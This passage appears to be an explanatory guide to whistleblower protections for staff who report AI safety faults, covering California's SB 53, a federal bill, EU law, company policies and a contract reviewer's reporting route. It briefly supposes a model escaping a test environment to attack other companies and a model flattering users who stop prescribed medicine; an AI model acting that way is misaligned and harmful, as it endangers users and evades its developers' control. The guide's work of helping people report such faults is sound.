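A report can also be worth checking even if it doesn't meet the legal test. In the earlier example, an 11 percent chance of danger justified comparing the summaries with the forms, but a reporter who thinks a fault is unlikely may not "believe" in it as the law requires. Dana should therefore report what she firmly believes, that three summaries left out a disability and that people could wrongly lose benefits. She can add that she doesn't know how widespread the problem is.

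### California's law for AI safety staff

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the state's main law on the most powerful AI models. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and face extra rules. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. Other developers may have qualified since then by training newer models.

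The law's special protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and some thefts of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). LawAI points out that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security and a narrow one only part of the safety team, so a court may have to decide.

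These employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, but the danger has to result from a catastrophic risk. In the definition reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

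- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

Few of the faults in earlier examples would qualify. The attack in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people and injured about two dozen, so even a warning that predicted it exactly would not have met the threshold. The wrong paracetamol doses could eventually harm more than 50 callers, but in separate calls rather than a single incident, and bad medical advice isn't on the list. A warning about a model breaking out of a test environment to attack other companies fits the list better, but the employee would need reasonable cause to believe the damage could reach the threshold.

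Developers can't retaliate against covered employees for reporting the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps employees who can't know a manager's motives. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, but a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

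### What the anonymous channel has to do

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. Under the law, as published on FindLaw, the company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused in a report.

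The monthly updates require a way to reply to an anonymous person, such as the case numbers ordinary hotlines use. The quarterly reports should make it harder for one manager to suppress a concern, because the directors will see it too.

An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. Someone can therefore properly report an honest but poorly supported suspicion and still have no claim under the law if the company identifies and punishes them. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the reporter. If only a dozen people can use the channel, a few details in a report may be enough to reveal who sent it.

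The law doesn't specify who should run the reporting channel. A company's lawyer owes a duty to the company, not to the employee who reports a concern, so employees should find out who will read a report before including identifying details.

### What section 1102.5 covers instead

California's older general law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees in every industry. According to the text at Counsel Stack, it covers employees who report information to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule.

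It does not cover a danger that breaks no law. The two laws together leave these gaps for people working in California:

| Person | Reporting a danger when no law is broken | Reporting a suspected violation of law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researcher at a frontier developer | Protected by SB 53 if the risk is catastrophic | Protected by section 1102.5, and by SB 53 for violations of its transparency rules |
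| Salesperson at the same developer | Not protected by either law | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Freelance model tester | Not protected by either law | Not protected, unless a court treats the tester as an employee |
| Data rater on an outsourcing firm's payroll | Not protected by either law | Protected by section 1102.5 against the outsourcing firm |
| Benefits caseworker | Not protected by either law | Protected by section 1102.5 |

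Contractors are the largest gap in legal protection for non-expert staff, because AI companies often use them to test models and judge their answers. LawAI thinks a long-term contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly responsible as employers. It suggests that AI developers make sure their contractors and service providers comply too. These arguments may help a worker in court, but few people would want to rely on them when deciding whether to report a concern.

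SB 53 helps ordinary employees indirectly by creating legal duties whose violation they can report under section 1102.5. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risks. A salesperson who learns that the company skipped a safety test promised in its framework can report this without judging how dangerous the model is.

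Staff outside AI companies can check whether the fault may have breached a legal duty. If Dana's tool causes her office to refuse eligible applicants, the office may be violating benefits or disability law. In California, a separate law protects nurses and other health facility staff who complain about the quality or safety of patient care.

Some other states protect reports of danger directly. Illinois requires only a good-faith belief that an employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", and its law covers employees in every industry. New York's law also covers dangers to public health or safety and extends to independent contractors.

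### The federal bill

U.S. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with four colleagues in May 2025. The bill would apply much more widely than SB 53. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work, so it could apply to a private hospital or helpline as well as an AI company. It excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor, which could leave out some office assistants.

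The bill protects people who report weak security around advanced AI, a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They must reasonably believe that this has happened. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes this as a good-faith requirement, but the text of the bill is stricter.

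A danger can be substantial and specific without threatening 50 people. Federal law already protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Ruth's report would be strong on all three factors, since 3 of 20 answers gave adults a dangerous dose and a caller could act on the next such answer the same day. A complaint that a model "feels too flattering" would be weak, but it would be stronger if the reviewer could point to a dozen chats in which the model praised someone for stopping prescribed medicine.

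In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that the bill's words "appropriately respond" would make a whistleblower establish both the danger and the employer's poor response. An employer could then cite even a superficial response as a defence. Because the bill protects reasonable beliefs, the whistleblower might not have to prove that the response was actually inadequate. But non-expert staff often don't know what the engineers have done, and they may make a first report before the employer has had any chance to respond. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase.

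They also identify a gap for outside evaluators, who often work for an organisation that a lab has invited to test its models. Data raters could face a similar problem. If an outsourcing firm pays a rater, the AI developer may not be the rater's "employer" under the bill, and might then be free to ask the firm to take the rater off the project. The bill also protects internal reports only if they are made to someone who works for the reporter's own employer, so a rater's warning to one of the developer's engineers might not be covered.

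A person who won a retaliation case would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. A reviewer who lost ten months' pay at $4,000 a month would receive $80,000 in doubled pay, plus interest. No contract could waive these rights. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to go further and make the law presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise.

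None of this was law by mid-October 2026. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally has to pass. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. It describes contractor protection as an improvement in the defence version, though the original bill already covered independent contractors.

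A House draft of the defence bill proposed a system for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department. The system would include protected disclosures, though Brown, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, calls other details vague. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. By 15 October, only a committee had approved the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

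Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code forbids employers to retaliate against people working on federal contracts and grants for certain reports, including reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Congress may extend these protections. Newsroom America reports that the House listed an Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act for its floor on 30 November 2026. A 2025 Senate bill with almost the same name would protect whistleblowers, including contractors, when a federal employee orders the reprisal.

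### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

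Those standards could require a working channel for staff, including contractors, and have auditors test it, but nobody can tell whether they will do so until they are published. A voluntary commitment also doesn't give employees who lose their jobs the right to sue.

### Europe's wider protection

The European Union protects more kinds of workers. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, the self-employed, trainees, former staff, and people working for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. They need reasonable grounds to believe, when they report, that the information is true, but their motive doesn't matter. Employers with at least 50 workers generally have to run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

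Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to reports that someone has broken the Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office reply through a secure inbox. Until August 2026, the directive protected people who used the tool only if the problem also fell under another area it covers, such as product safety or data protection.

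These other areas are still useful because a fault may not break the AI Act. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include many tools used to decide on public benefits, have their own timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, so a caseworker should check which duties apply on the day of the report. If Dana worked in the EU, she might do better to report that the tool was producing inaccurate personal data, because EU data protection law has required accuracy since 2018.

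The directive can also protect someone who goes to the public, generally when the authorities received a report but did not take appropriate action in time, or when there is an imminent danger to the public. Neither SB 53 nor the American federal bill has such a provision.

### What the companies publish

Company policies can cover concerns that no law mentions, but only if staff can find them. The main published routes are these:

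| Company | What it has published |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A full policy on raising concerns, with routes through managers, human resources, legal and compliance staff, and an integrity line that takes anonymous reports |
| Anthropic | A promise in its 2024 scaling policy that staff can anonymously report breaches of that policy |
| Google | A code of conduct that directs staff to managers, human resources and an ethics team |
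| Microsoft | Standards of conduct, and an integrity website that also accepts reports from outsiders |
| Meta | A code of conduct with a reporting line |
| xAI | A statement in its 2025 risk framework that employees can warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |

Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's codes deal mainly with misconduct. Records of corporate hotlines suggest that a report of a software fault could easily go to the wrong department. Anthropic's promise is more relevant to AI system behavior, but it concerns breaches of one safety policy. A data rater who thinks the scoring instructions reward bad answers may not know whether any of these channels would accept the report.

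In July 2025, AIWI and other groups began a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, OpenAI was the only large developer that had published its policy in full. The campaign also asked companies to publish evidence that their whistleblowing systems work, such as how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Even without those figures, a published policy would let contractors read the rules before they have a concern to report.

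Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed not to retaliate against workers who give the AI Office information about serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed that chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code.

### Confidentiality and OpenAI's dismissals

People can get into trouble even over a protected concern if they share it with the wrong person or reveal too much. OpenAI once required departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. LawAI warns that broad confidentiality agreements can still deter people from reporting, even where a court might refuse to enforce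 them.

Companies have real secrets to protect, and if any mention of safety excused a disclosure, an employee could take a model's design to a competitor. Since 2016, American law has allowed people to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover disclosures about dangers that break no law, or disclosures to journalists. Separately, federal health privacy rules let hospital staff give patient information to certain oversight bodies or their own lawyer if they believe in good faith that care is endangering patients.

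On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

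The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

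Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something the permission didn't cover. A company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against people whose criticism it dislikes. The messages, the researchers' instructions and OpenAI's treatment of similar breaches would help to show what happened.

SB 53 might not have protected the conversations with METR, even if they concerned a catastrophic risk, because private evaluators are not among the recipients it lists. Staff whose job includes talking to outsiders should therefore ask for written instructions about what they may share. If they think those instructions hide a danger, telling the attorney general is much safer than telling an evaluator or a reporter.

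Motive is also hard to prove in an earlier case that Sayidali and colleagues describe. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues propose would help in cases like this because the company would have to produce its evidence. Companies could still dismiss people for genuine misconduct.

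### Advice before a report

Staff at AI companies who aren't sure whether a concern is serious can get anonymous advice through AIWI's *Third Opinion* before they report anything. For example, a chat reviewer could ask, "What comparison would show whether an update has made a chatbot more flattering?" without revealing the company or the model.

The lawyer Kevin Frazier proposed a hotline in *Why we need an AI safety hotline*, published by MIT Technology Review in 2024. Employees could call it to get an expert's informal opinion on whether a worry deserved a formal report. Many people would find this less daunting than accusing their employer, and it might stop some false alarms before they reached a regulator.

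An adviser can be wrong, though, and knows only what the caller describes. An expert who hears that one answer in 20 was odd may dismiss a fault that the developer could confirm from its logs in an hour. A caller who is told "That sounds normal" should therefore ask what evidence would change the expert's mind. Asking for advice doesn't count as reporting to the employer or the authorities, so it may not give the caller legal protection and won't oblige anyone to act.

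These services are mainly for people who work at AI companies. A nurse or caseworker could get more practical help from a union or an employment lawyer. In Britain, the charity Protect runs a free, confidential advice line on whistleblowing for workers in any field.

### A route for a contract reviewer

Suppose Omar works in Sacramento for an outsourcing firm that reviews chats for a large AI developer. He isn't on the developer's safety team. Since an update, he thinks the model has become too flattering. He has marked 14 chats this week in which it praised a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medicine, compared with 3 in a week before the update when he read about as many chats. He could proceed like this:

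1. He records the chat numbers, dates and exact answers inside the system he uses for work. He doesn't forward chats to his own email, because that could break privacy rules and give his employer a reason to dismiss him. If a user seems to be in immediate danger, he follows the emergency procedure for that user straight away.

2. The same day, he writes to his team leader at the outsourcing firm. He gives both counts, explains that users could become seriously ill, and asks for the developer to compare the old and new versions on the same questions. He asks for a reply by Friday and for the name of the person who will make the comparison. If his instructions allow it, he copies in the developer's quality team.

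3. If Friday passes without an answer, he checks whether the developer's hotline accepts reports from suppliers' staff. The anonymous channel under SB 53 may be closed to him, since he isn't one of the developer's covered employees. He describes the problem as a fault in the model, so that nobody treats it as a complaint about his team leader.

4. He asks an employment lawyer which laws apply before he contacts anyone outside the two companies. He can also ask *Third Opinion* about the evidence, without naming the developer or quoting a chat.

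5. With the lawyer, he looks for a legal violation. Flattery alone probably isn't one, and it doesn't meet SB 53's catastrophic threshold. But if the developer tells customers that its model always advises people to see a doctor before stopping medicine, and Omar's chats show that it doesn't, the claim may break consumer protection law. He could then report it to the state attorney general, and section 1102.5 would forbid the outsourcing firm to punish him if he had reasonable cause to believe that the claim was illegal.

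6. He keeps copies of his own appraisals, contract and pay records, and a dated note of when he sent each report. If the developer asks the outsourcing firm to take him off the project, he writes down who told him and what reason they gave. His lawyer can then consider whether the developer was also his employer under California law.

If Omar were a freelancer, section 1102.5 might not protect him, so he should see the lawyer before sending the first email if he can do so the same day. If he did the same job in Dublin, the EU directive would cover him whether he was a freelancer or an employee of the outsourcing firm, provided his report concerned a breach of EU law. He could take that report to the AI Office without going to either company first.
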